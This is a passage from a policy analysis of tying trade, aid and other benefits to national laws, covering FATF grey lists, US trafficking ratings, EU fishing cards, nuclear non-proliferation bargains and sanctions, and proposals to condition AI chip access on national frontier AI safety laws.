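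An earlier blacklist, begun in 2000, was more openly hostile than the present lists, which date from 2010. Members dropped it in 2006, largely because the World Bank and the IMF strongly criticised it, according to *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020). Morse thinks the grey list's cooperative wording helps members avoid the political consequences of openly punishing another country.

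### Whether listing led countries to pass laws

About 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, and more than 100 had them six years later. Morse argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) and in a later book that blacklisting caused much of this increase. After five years, almost every listed country had adopted a strong law, compared with about 25% of unlisted countries. Morse also reports that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one.

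The two results are consistent if the eightfold difference refers to the chance of passing a law in any given month. If 75% of unlisted countries still have no strong law after five years, a rate eight times as high would leave 0.75⁸, or about 10%, without one.

In 2009, none of the countries that the FATF later listed had a strong law, compared with about 20% of those it never listed. The listed countries then overtook unlisted ones such as Germany and Brazil. This makes it unlikely that the FATF simply listed governments that were about to act anyway.

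The comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from banks. Listed countries had also promised other governments that they would carry out an action plan, and the plan could require them to pass the law. But Morse found that countries acted fastest where cross-border banking was most important, as we would expect if market pressure mattered. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad lobbied for reform. Turkey is a less clear case, because the FATF also threatened to suspend its membership.

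### What listing costs

Estimates of the financial damage vary widely. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui used data on 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF had grey-listed, and found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, this would be a loss of $325 million to $650 million a quarter around the time of listing.

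Banks may start to withdraw during the evaluation, well before the FATF publishes its decision. Lagarda and Verastegui therefore also looked for a sudden change at the date of publication, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This suggests that the listing itself does damage, beyond the effect of what banks had already learned about the country. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

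Case-Ruchala and Nance doubt Morse's finding that listing countries reduced foreign banks' lending. Gaps in the data had left only 10 of the 47 listed countries in Morse's analysis, and the effect disappeared when Case-Ruchala and Nance included all 47. Their larger comparison left out control variables such as economic growth, but removing these from the ten-country analysis hardly changed its result. The missing countries therefore probably explain the difference.

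In Lagarda and Verastegui's simplest comparison, the fall in bank inflows was not statistically significant. It became significant only after they controlled for conditions such as American interest rates. They also cite a study of international payment messages by Collin and colleagues (2016), which found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments but sent about as many as before. Overall, the evidence suggests a moderate cost for some countries, probably well below the IMF paper's estimate.

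Listing a country could change its laws even where the cost is small, because a finance minister who expects heavy losses may act before finding out whether they would occur. This pressure may weaken as more governments are listed without much harm.

Lagarda and Verastegui also estimate that removal from the list brings back only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows. If a country lost $500 million a quarter, removal would bring back $200 million to $350 million of it. A government therefore gains more by avoiding being listed than by reforming afterward. More generally, Morse points out that governments can lift a sanction but can't order banks to return.

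### Laws passed and laws applied

The FATF gives countries separate scores for their laws and for how well those laws work. In 2022 it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the countries it had assessed scored low or moderate on whether banks and other businesses were actually preventing money laundering. Similarly, 52% of countries had the laws needed to find out who really controls a company, but only 9% did so effectively.

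*Estimating Money Launderings Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96% of states comply or largely comply with the FATF's rule that money laundering must be a crime. Yet leaks such as the Panama Papers showed banks and law firms around the world routinely ignoring the rules. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and J. C. Sharman tested compliance by posing as customers and asking more than 3,700 firms to set up companies. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries, so pressure on the havens may have improved practice as well as law.

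Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) found that wealth and size are the main factors behind differences in countries' compliance, probably because many of the costs are fixed. Federici argues in *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints in FATF Evaluations* that reviewers expect too much because they treat weak institutions as background rather than as a cause of poor results.

The FATF's new round of reviews, whose first reports came out in December 2025, gives more weight to results. This should reduce the reward for compliance on paper, but Morse notes that experts don't fully agree on what an effective system looks like. Inspectors could score DNA screening more easily by placing decoy orders, much as Findley and colleagues tested companies, but they would need to test enough firms to avoid judging a country by its best ones.

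### The American trafficking report

The US State Department has published a report on human trafficking every year since 2001. It places countries in three tiers, with Tier 1 the best, and in 2004 it added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. A country in Tier 3 can lose some American aid, but this has rarely happened, partly because of waivers.

Kelley and Simmons, in *Politics by Number*, studied which countries made all forms of trafficking a crime between 2000 and 2011. Compared with countries not in the report, those in it were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to do so in any given year. The likelihood varied with their rating:

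| Rating | Likelihood of criminalising trafficking, compared with countries not in the report |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

American aid had little effect on its own, and countries that criminalised trafficking received no extra aid. This suggests that embarrassment mattered more than money. Pakistan's interior ministry, for example, publicly took credit when the United States removed the country from its trafficking watch list.

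The United States mainly rated countries with a known trafficking problem, and such countries may have had more reason to pass a law. But Kelley and Simmons found no sign that the United States gave bad ratings to governments that were about to act anyway. Repressive governments were more likely to receive a bad rating and less likely to change their laws. The study measured the content of the laws but not whether police used them.

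A government that issues ratings alone can also more easily adjust them to suit its other interests. In 2015 the United States raised Malaysia from Tier 3 to the watch list, which removed an obstacle to a trade agreement that included both countries. Reuters reported that senior diplomats had overruled the State Department's trafficking experts on Malaysia and several other countries.

### The European Union's fishing cards

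The European Union's scheme against illegal fishing, in force since 2010, combines a public warning with a trade penalty. The European Commission gives a "yellow card" to a country that fails to control its fishing fleet or to keep illegally caught fish out of its exports. If the country does not improve, it can receive a "red card", which leads to a ban on imports of fish caught by its vessels. A yellow card does not block trade, but it gives European buyers a reason to look for other suppliers.

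Thailand, a major seafood exporter, received a yellow card in April 2015. Faced with the threat of losing the EU market, it passed a new fisheries law that year, required larger boats to carry tracking devices and inspected boats in port. The Commission lifted the card in January 2019. The fishing industry complained for years about the law's penalties, and in December 2024 the lower house of the Thai parliament voted to relax parts of the law.

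Other countries responded more slowly or not at all. Vietnam received a yellow card in October 2017 and still had it eight years later, while Cambodia has been under an import ban since 2014. The EU has given yellow cards to South Korea and Taiwan, which are rich, but in the scheme's first fifteen years it gave none to China, which has the world's largest distant-water fleet. Smaller exporters could reasonably suspect that a country's importance to Europe affected whether it received a card.

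### Complaints about the FATF's lists and its reforms

The FATF faces the same suspicion. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts 87 countries that the FATF had listed, with more in Africa than in any other region. The United States has never been listed, although the FATF gave it a failing grade on company ownership in 2016. In March 2025 the United States exempted American companies from the ownership register it had created to correct this.

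The FATF has grey-listed at least eighteen official American allies, according to Lawfare, so being a US ally is not enough to keep a country off the list. Published thresholds for poor ratings also limit members' discretion, though not completely. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, and India's foreign minister said in 2021 that it was there because of India's efforts. Pakistan had real weaknesses to correct, but such remarks make the process look like a contest between rivals.

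In October 2024 the FATF changed its listing criteria to concentrate on its own members, high-income countries and countries with large financial sectors. It will normally review the least developed countries for listing only if they pose a significant risk, and it gives them two years to improve instead of one. The June 2026 list still included Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen, which the FATF had added under the old criteria.

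Charities have suffered when governments used the FATF's standards to justify controlling them. After a critical FATF report, Turkey passed a law in December 2020 that let its interior ministry suspend charity leaders facing terrorism charges. The FATF grey-listed Turkey the following year anyway, and said Turkey should not disrupt legitimate charities. In 2023 the FATF revised its recommendation to ask governments to apply controls only to charities at risk of abuse by terrorists, and in proportion to that risk. A government that wants to silence its critics can still claim to follow the standard, but the FATF's reviewers now have a clearer basis for objecting.

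The effect on ordinary payments is harder to correct. Some Caribbean countries have gone from four or five international banks to one, Morse says, and Vanuatu and Nauru temporarily lost all their banking links, though banks withdrew for several reasons. In *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, Morse also finds that international financial rules reduced trade finance and exports in weaker economies. The FATF has urged banks to judge customers individually rather than abandon whole countries, and in 2025 it revised its standards to encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. Banks may be slow to follow this advice because they would still be fined for misjudging a customer, while most of the benefit of keeping a poor country connected goes to other people.

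Most of the roughly 200 countries and territories committed to the standards have no vote on them, because the FATF has only about 40 members. Morse says that many joined regional bodies under pressure, and that a country such as Fiji may reasonably ask why it needs the same laws as a financial centre. The FATF now invites some non-members to its meetings through a Guest Initiative, but its members still make the decisions. Giving every country a vote would be fairer but might weaken the rules. Morse thinks the FATF could agree on strict standards partly because it had few members.

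## Trade and aid tied to rules on weapons of mass destruction

Rules on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons are the closest precedent for tying benefits to laws meant to prevent global catastrophe. One government's weapons programme, or its failure to control exports, can endanger people everywhere, and other governments have used trade, technology, aid and sanctions to influence what it does. The comparison is imperfect because a government that gives up nuclear weapons may leave its country less safe from its enemies, while a DNA screening law adds only some expense and delay.

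### The European Union's weapons clause

In November 2003 the European Union's governments decided that every new or revised agreement combining trade with political matters should include a clause on weapons of mass destruction. They had quarrelled over the invasion of Iraq that spring and wanted a common policy of their own. They modelled the clause on the Union's human rights clause, as Grip explains in *The EU Non-Proliferation Clause* (2009). It has three parts, which require each side to:

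1. comply fully with the disarmament and non-proliferation obligations it already has, and apply them in its own country;
2. take steps to join and apply the other relevant treaties;
3. set up effective export controls, with penalties, that also cover goods in transit and civilian technology with military uses.

Only the first part is always an essential element, so only a breach of that part automatically gives the other side grounds to suspend the agreement. The Union can give the other two parts the same status case by case, but by 2009 it had rarely done so.

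This makes the clause least effective for the countries that pose the greatest danger. The first part creates no new duties and provides for no inspections, so a country that has joined few treaties has few obligations it could breach. When Syria negotiated an agreement with the Union, it belonged to neither the chemical nor the biological weapons convention. It objected to the part about joining more treaties, and the two sides agreed on a text that treated only existing obligations and Security Council resolutions as essential. The agreement never entered into force.

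The Union's progress reports were more favourable. By 2009 they listed almost 100 countries that had finished negotiating agreements with some version of the clause, but Grip found that only two such agreements were in force. The reports counted how often the clause appeared and did not track whether any country had changed its policy.

### Ten years of the clause

Grip (2014), in *The European Union's Weapons of Mass Destruction Non-Proliferation Clause*, judged the clause's value and impact to be very limited. South Korea had joined all the main weapons treaties, but when trade talks began in 2007 it asked for separate trade and political agreements. The weapons clause went into the political one, without the usual wording on goods in transit. Canada's clause also went into a separate political agreement, signed in 2016. Under that agreement, a particularly serious violation of non-proliferation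 obligations could be grounds for ending the trade agreement, so putting the clause in a separate agreement does not always remove its link to trade.

Friendly countries had understandable reasons to resist the clause. It begins by declaring the spread of weapons of mass destruction one of the most serious threats to international security, and governments prefer to make such judgements themselves. Some asked why the Union wanted a legal promise if it did not suspect them of anything. The clause could also turn voluntary export guidelines into legal duties, which was a constitutional problem for some countries.

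Poorer countries had less power to refuse. Under the Union's agreement with African, Caribbean and Pacific states, a party suspected of breaching its obligations had to supply all the information needed to examine the case. The duty applied to both sides, but Grip finds it hard to imagine a European government giving sensitive information to one of these states. The African, Caribbean and Pacific states could easily see the clause as discriminatory, especially as few of them posed any weapons risk.

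Neither India nor China had signed an agreement containing the clause by 2014, despite years of talks. The Union did not use the clause with Pakistan or Israel either, although both, like India, have nuclear weapons and have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It gave Israel freer farm trade and full access to European research funds. Its cooperation agreement with Pakistan was ratified on 29 April 2004, months after the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to his part in a network that had supplied nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. European officials told Grip that the negotiations were too long and complex to add the clause.

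The Union had another chance to set weapons conditions when it offered Pakistan extra tariff cuts after the floods of 2010. The European Parliament added a human rights condition to the cuts, but the Union chose not to add one on weapons. There is a good case for keeping weapons conditions out of disaster relief, because the civilians who need it cannot wait for diplomats to agree, but tariff cuts are not relief supplies.

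The clause gave European officials a reason to raise non-proliferation with governments that might otherwise have paid it little attention. These discussions could have led to training or equipment for export inspectors, but the EU's diplomatic service was reluctant to say that they had.

### Whether the clause changed conduct

A later study, *The WMD Non-proliferation Clause in EU Trade Agreements* (2022), is more favourable. It finds that the clause improved countries' conduct when it was in a bilateral agreement, but not when it was in a regional one. This may be because suspending a regional agreement would also punish the offender's neighbours, which makes the threat of suspension less credible.

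The result depends heavily on what counts as better conduct. *The WMD non-proliferation clause in EU trade agreements* (Donkervoort, 2020), a master's thesis from the same university, shows how difficult this is to measure. Of the sixteen countries whose agreements had been in force long enough to study, Donkervoort could match only two with similar countries that had no such clause. The thesis compares Albania with North Macedonia and Indonesia with Paraguay on measures such as acceptance of nuclear inspections, participation in treaty conferences, ratifications and progress on export controls.

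Albania and Indonesia kept existing obligations and controlled exports better than their counterparts, though Donkervoort calls the evidence thin. They were no more likely to join new treaties. Most of the improvements came after the agreements took effect, as we would expect if the clause had caused them.

Other explanations are plausible too. Albania wanted to join the European Union and had to adopt its export rules anyway. Indonesia's agreement was a general framework for cooperation that did not cut tariffs, so it had little trade to lose. Paraguay's income per person was also about 75% higher than Indonesia's in the year of comparison. Most importantly, none of the four countries was trying to build a nuclear weapon. Sending more diplomats to a conference may show goodwill, but it is weak evidence that a trade clause could restrain a government that wanted such a weapon.

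The 2022 study and Grip's assessment can both be right. The clause may have encouraged modest improvements in willing countries but had no effect on the countries that worried the Union most, because they had refused the clause or the Union had never asked them to accept it.

### The clause and India in 2026

The trade agreement the Union and India concluded in January 2026 is a good test of whether the Union still insists on the clause. None of the 20 chapters in the European Commission's *EU-India Free Trade Agreement* is about weapons. *Chapter 20 Final Provisions* (2026), published by India's Department of Commerce, does contain an essential element, but it refers only to the first paragraph of the two sides' 1994 cooperation agreement (available on EUR-Lex), which covers human rights and democratic principles.

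The campaign group CSW (2026) thinks the Union is extremely unlikely to use even the human rights clause, because the decision would have to come from the highest political level. Still, the clause shows that India could accept an essential element in a trade agreement, so the lack of a weapons clause seems to reflect what the two sides wanted rather than a legal obstacle.

The Council of the European Union's *Security and Defence Partnership* (2026) covers weapons instead, providing for regular talks with India on non-proliferation and disarmament. It states that it is not legally binding, and it attaches no trade benefit to the talks. India has thus negotiated better access to the European market that does not depend on its conduct on weapons, though the trade agreement is not yet in force. The European Union's ambassador expected the two sides to sign it in December 2026, according to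 Deccan Chronicle's *India-EU FTA Expected to Be Signed in Dec* (2026), and it could take effect by mid-2027.

### Civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, is itself a linked bargain. It let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons. Other members promised not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. In return, they would get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

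The treaty also discourages countries from staying out. Members may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting rules that track nuclear material. Since 1992, the main exporters have generally required buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, not just on their purchases. Countries outside the treaty therefore have difficulty buying reactors and fuel. Of the UN's members, only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. Some proposals for sharing AI chips use the same exchange as a model.

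Many countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not want nuclear weapons, and gained more from their neighbours' promise not to build them than from access to civilian nuclear technology. Others relied on an American or Soviet promise of protection. The treaty's almost universal membership therefore does not show that the offer of technology persuaded countries to join.

Rewarding countries with civilian nuclear assistance can also increase the risk that they develop weapons. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and civilian projects train people who could later work on weapons. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they faced threats to their security. The assistance may not explain the whole difference,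 because some countries may have sought it because they already wanted weapons. Tariff cuts on goods such as clothing avoid this problem, since they do not supply technology or training that could be used to make weapons.

The United States adds its own conditions through "123 agreements", named after a section of its Atomic Energy Act. A country must have one before it can buy American reactors or nuclear fuel. Donkervoort notes that the law sets nine non-proliferation criteria, including lasting safeguards, a ban on using the material for explosives, and an American right to demand the material back if the buyer tests a nuclear device. These conditions still matter after the sale because a reactor needs fuel and parts for decades.

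Buyers' bargaining power affects the terms. The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, the two main routes to material for a bomb. It also secured the right to ask for new terms if the United States offered a neighbour a better deal. Saudi Arabia has long resisted making the same promise.

India obtained a much larger exception in 2008, when the exporting countries exempted it from the rule requiring safeguards on all nuclear activities, although it had tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. India put its civilian reactors under safeguards and kept its weapons programme separate. Countries that had given up the option of nuclear weapons to obtain civilian technology could reasonably ask why India received the technology while keeping its weapons. India had long argued that the NPT was discriminatory because it let five countries keep weapons only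 because they had tested them first. It also pointed out that it had never signed the treaty and so had not broken it.

### American sanctions laws

In 1976 and 1977 the United States Congress passed laws to cut off aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology without accepting the required safeguards. Later laws added penalties for nuclear tests. Because the laws specified the penalties, a government could know before starting a programme what it would lose.

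Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that it is misleading to judge these laws only by the sanctions the United States actually imposed, a measure by which their record looks poor. Suppose ten governments want nuclear weapons and eight of them depend on American trade, aid or protection. If the threat of sanctions deters those eight, the United States will impose sanctions only on the other two. If both carry on, the record will show two failures and no successes, although the policy prevented eight programmes.

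Miller tested this idea on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. After the United States made its threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, countries that depended on the United States were less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes. Sanctions rarely stopped programmes that had already begun. The governments that went ahead tended to be isolated and had less to lose.

South Korea's history also fits the argument. In 1975 American officials threatened to withhold finance for a civilian reactor and warned that the alliance was at risk. South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant early in 1976. But this came before the new laws, and the United States also had troops defending the country. A government that lacks such close ties can't expect a similar threat to work as well.

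Few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons, so Miller's statistical results depend on a small number of decisions. The results may also partly reflect other changes in the 1970s, when more countries were joining the NPT and exporters were tightening their controls. Even so, the study is useful evidence for linkage because it examines the period before a government commits to a weapons program, when a successful threat would have its effect. Similarly, a country that has not yet built a hazardous industry should be easier to influence than one whose companies already profit from it.

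### Pakistan and the cost of waivers

A government may waive its sanctions when it needs the target's help, as the United States did with Pakistan. Pakistan began its nuclear weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war with India, and the United States cut off aid in 1979 because of Pakistan's work on uranium enrichment. That December, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The United States needed to supply the Afghan resistance through Pakistan, so in 1981 Congress allowed a waiver of the sanctions and the Reagan administration offered $3.2 billion in aid over six years.

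In 1985 Congress made further aid to Pakistan depend on the president certifying each year that the country did not possess a nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush certified this until 1989, but Bush refused in 1990, the year after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan. By then Pakistan was able to build a bomb. It tested several nuclear devices in May 1998, shortly after India did, and the United States imposed sanctions on both countries. The United States eased some sanctions within months and lifted most of the rest in September 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help against the Taliban and al-Qaeda.

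In the terms of the earlier aid example, *q*, the chance of receiving the money without complying, was close to one during most of the 1980s. Pakistan had good reason to expect that the United States would again put its strategic interests first. This is consistent with Miller's claim that the sanctions laws deterred new programmes, because Pakistan's programme began before those laws. But it shows that a country's dependence is not enough to deter it, because a threat loses credibility when the stronger country depends on the weaker one for something it wants more than compliance.

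Many Pakistanis resented that the annual certification applied only to their country, although India had tested a nuclear device in 1974. When the aid stopped, the United States also withheld fighter aircraft that Pakistan had already paid for. Many Pakistanis concluded that the United States had cared about the bomb only when it no longer needed Pakistan as an ally, and that giving up the bomb would have left Pakistan without a reliable protector against India.

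### Paying for restraint

Other governments have offered money, energy or relief from sanctions to countries that already had nuclear weapons or the means to make them.

| | What the country agreed to give up | What it was to receive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, after 1991 | Nuclear weapons left by the Soviet Union | Aid and security assurances, with reactor fuel for Ukraine | All warheads removed by 1996, but Russia later attacked Ukraine |
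| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium production, first frozen and later dismantled | Two power reactors, with fuel oil until they were ready | Collapsed in 2002–2003, with a first nuclear test in 2006 |
| Iran, 2015 | Most of its enriched uranium and much of its capacity to enrich more | Relief from sanctions | United States left in 2018, and UN sanctions returned in 2025 |

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with roughly 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined. Moscow still controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine was not a fully independent nuclear power. To become one, it would have had to build its own command system and replace ageing weapons while its economy was collapsing. The United States and other countries also made clear that keeping the weapons would damage relations.

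In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia in return for fuel for its power stations, American money and relief from energy debts. That December, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine had wanted firmer guarantees, but the memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend it. The fuel and money helped complete the transfer in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022.

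Step-by-step payments protected both sides while Ukraine transferred its warheads, but the security promise had to last indefinitely. Once the last warhead was gone, Ukraine had nothing left to withhold if Russia broke its word. A safety law is easier to reverse than disarmament, so a country that does not receive its promised tariff cut can repeal the law. This makes the country more willing to accept the bargain, but it also means the other side must keep providing the benefit.

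North Korea and the United States tried to protect themselves by carrying out their bargain in stages. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium reactor and let inspectors monitor it. The United States arranged 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and organised a consortium to build two power reactors that would be harder to use for weapons. North Korea was to dismantle its old facilities only as the new reactors neared completion.

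The freeze lasted about eight years and kept North Korea from making plutonium at the site. But the oil often arrived late, and construction of the reactors fell years behind schedule. Congress disliked paying a hostile dictatorship, while North Korea complained that the United States had not normalised relations as promised. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. The consortium stopped the oil deliveries, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the NPT. The agreement had delayed plutonium production, but it had covered the known plutonium site much better than any activity elsewhere.

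The European Union first tried to influence Iran through ordinary trade. Grip reports that in 2001 the EU was ready to negotiate a trade and cooperation agreement, and that the draft became a model for the weapons clause. After inspectors learned of undeclared nuclear sites, the EU offered Iran economic benefits in return for restraint, but Iran rejected the offer in 2005 and resumed work on enrichment.

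The 2015 agreement followed much stronger sanctions on Iranian oil and banking. It limited Iran to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for 15 years. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump nevertheless took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. European governments wanted to keep the agreement, but European companies left Iran to protect their business in the United States. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and by 2021 was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the level used in weapons.

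Iran could fairly say that it had complied and still lost the reward. A government offered a similar bargain would therefore have to consider whether the next American president would keep it.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran solved a common problem with threats to withdraw a benefit, which is that another party can block the withdrawal. Permanent members of the Security Council can normally veto new sanctions. Under the agreement, however, a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring back the old UN sanctions in 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, so Russia or China could not prevent their return.

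Britain, France and Germany started this process on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China rejected the move as unlawful. The sanctions added less pressure than they would have earlier, because Iran had been under American sanctions since 2018 and knew how to sell oil despite them. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June, and Iran had responded by restricting inspections. The IAEA could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The United States and Israel attacked again, on a larger scale, at the end of February 2026, while American and Iranian negotiators were still in talks. An automatic penalty could restore the sanctions, but not the inspections or Iran's confidence that it would be rewarded for complying.

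### Security Council Resolution 1540

The Security Council has also tried ordering states to pass laws, without offering a reward for compliance. Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004 after the discovery of Khan's network, requires every state to prohibit terrorists and other private actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure dangerous materials, police their borders and control exports. Unlike a treaty, the resolution binds countries whether or not they agree to it.

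The main objection to Security Council Resolution 1540 is that fifteen governments made a general law for the whole world, and the five with permanent seats are the same five whose nuclear weapons the NPT accepts. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, questioned its right to legislate for other states but voted for the final text. Supporters replied that a treaty would take years to negotiate and that terrorists could exploit any country that stayed out.

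By 2022, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent at least one report on how they were carrying out the resolution. Reporting is a poor measure of compliance because a government can file a report that lists very few laws. In 2006, the committee that oversees the resolution counted 65 states with laws against the spread of these weapons to private actors. In its 2011 report, it counted 140. Some of the increase may reflect better information rather than new laws. The committee does not declare states compliant or non-compliant, so there is no official count of states that meet every requirement. Its reviews have found larger gaps in controls on biological materials than in controls on nuclear ones.

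The resolution invites governments to help states that lack lawyers, inspectors or equipment. The committee passes requests on to possible donors but cannot make them help. A poor country with no nuclear or biotechnology industry may therefore have to spend scarce money on a danger that seems remote, even though it gets no tariff cut for complying and faces no set penalty for doing nothing.

The record on terrorist financing suggests that Security Council orders to pass laws achieve much more when a penalty backs them. The Council ordered every state to criminalize terrorist financing in 2001, but most of the countries that passed strong laws did so only after the FATF began its current lists of countries with weak controls.

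## Proposals to tie trade and AI chips to national AI safety laws

Resolution 1540 requires every state to pass laws but doesn't reward those that do. Most proposals for spreading AI safety laws would add a reward, usually access to AI chips. Companies use thousands of these specialised processors to train and run the largest models. Very few companies can make the chips, so the governments that control their export could refuse them to countries without a safety law.

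### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, brought this kind of linkage into AI policy. They are mainly concerned with "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety. Their proposed International AI Organization would work in four steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing frontier AI.
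2. Each country puts the standards into its own law, and its own regulator applies them to companies.
3. The organisation decides whether the country's laws and oversight meet the standards. This is jurisdictional certification, because it covers a whole country and not a single company.
4. Members ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop selling those countries AI chips.

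National regulators would deal with the companies, so a government with leading AI developers would not have to open those companies' secrets to foreign inspectors. A country with too few experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. The board would include countries with and without frontier AI, technical experts and civil society groups, partly to keep members from using certification for unrelated political ends. The plan leaves out military and intelligence systems, where Trager and colleagues expect slower progress, so a certified country could still build a dangerous model for its armed forces.

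These proposals borrow from the Financial Action Task Force and from the bodies that set standards for shipping and aviation. In aviation, for example, the United States checks whether other countries' aviation authorities meet international safety standards, and airlines from a country that fails may not add new flights to American airports. Mexico failed in May 2021, changed its civil aviation law in 2023, and regained its rating that September. But Mexico also wanted safe aircraft for its own passengers, and its airlines knew exactly which routes they were losing.

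In the strong version of the AI plan, a country must also write the import ban and the chip controls into its own law to be certified. Suppose a member exports $50 billion a year of goods made with AI to other members and could earn $2 billion by selling chips to an uncertified neighbour. Under the weak version, it loses nothing by making the sale unless other members decide to punish it. Under the strong version, the sale puts its certification at risk, and with it the $50 billion in annual exports. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual enforcement problem, because governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

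The organisation would still have to be willing to decertify a member, which is harder to imagine for the United States or China, whose AI other members may depend on, than for a small country. The strong version also does little until the group is large enough for exclusion to hurt, the same tipping-point problem a climate club faces. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start alone, which might encourage other governments to agree to a wider scheme.

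Customs officers would struggle to apply the import ban. A model can help design a car or write the software in a washing machine without leaving any trace in the product. The members of the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem when they considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and in 1993 they decided that such a ban was not feasible. A ban on AI services and on products that run an identifiable model would be easier to enforce, but it would affect less of a country's trade.

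### Chips in return for a law

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, released publicly in July 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with access to chips as its only leverage. A new International AI Agency would certify national rules on frontier AI, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips.

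The national law Belfield describes would require companies to tell the government before a very large training run and, later, to submit a risk assessment that a regulator could reject. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft, report large data centres, and share the results of safety tests. Regulators might eventually gain the power to block a model's release. The rules would apply to training runs above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold Belfield expects governments to raise over time.

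The agreement would develop in stages, beginning with a unique identity number for every advanced chip and a registry of owners. Random audits and security features built into the chips would come next. Members would use the agreement to reinforce the agency's safeguards only after that. Belfield thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each export-controlled nuclear good with both civilian and military uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

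The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in March 2025, focuses on the power to halt AI development. Members would require strict oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the models, their security and the companies' management. The treaty is called "conditional" because the network could halt development if the auditors found unacceptable risk.

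In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, published a much stricter draft agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and prohibit some AI research. All AI chips, except those in small groups, would have to be kept in facilities that inspectors could monitor.

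| Proposal | Law the country must pass | Who checks | Main gain | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Oversight of frontier AI and, in the strong version, trade bans on uncertified countries | An international organisation | Open trade in AI products and chips | Loss of that trade |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Risk assessments, security rules, data-centre reports and safety tests | An international agency | Advanced chips | No imports of advanced chips |
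| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audits above a computing threshold, with a power to halt | A network of national institutes | Assurance that other members' developers face the same audits | A halt to development |
| Draft agreement of November 2025 | Bans on large training runs and some research, and monitoring of chips | An international technical body, helped by members' intelligence services | Assurance that rivals have also stopped | No chips, then sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

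How much a government would give up depends heavily on the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Belfield. That is too little to trigger the scrutiny Belfield describes, but 20 times the limit in the 2025 draft agreement.

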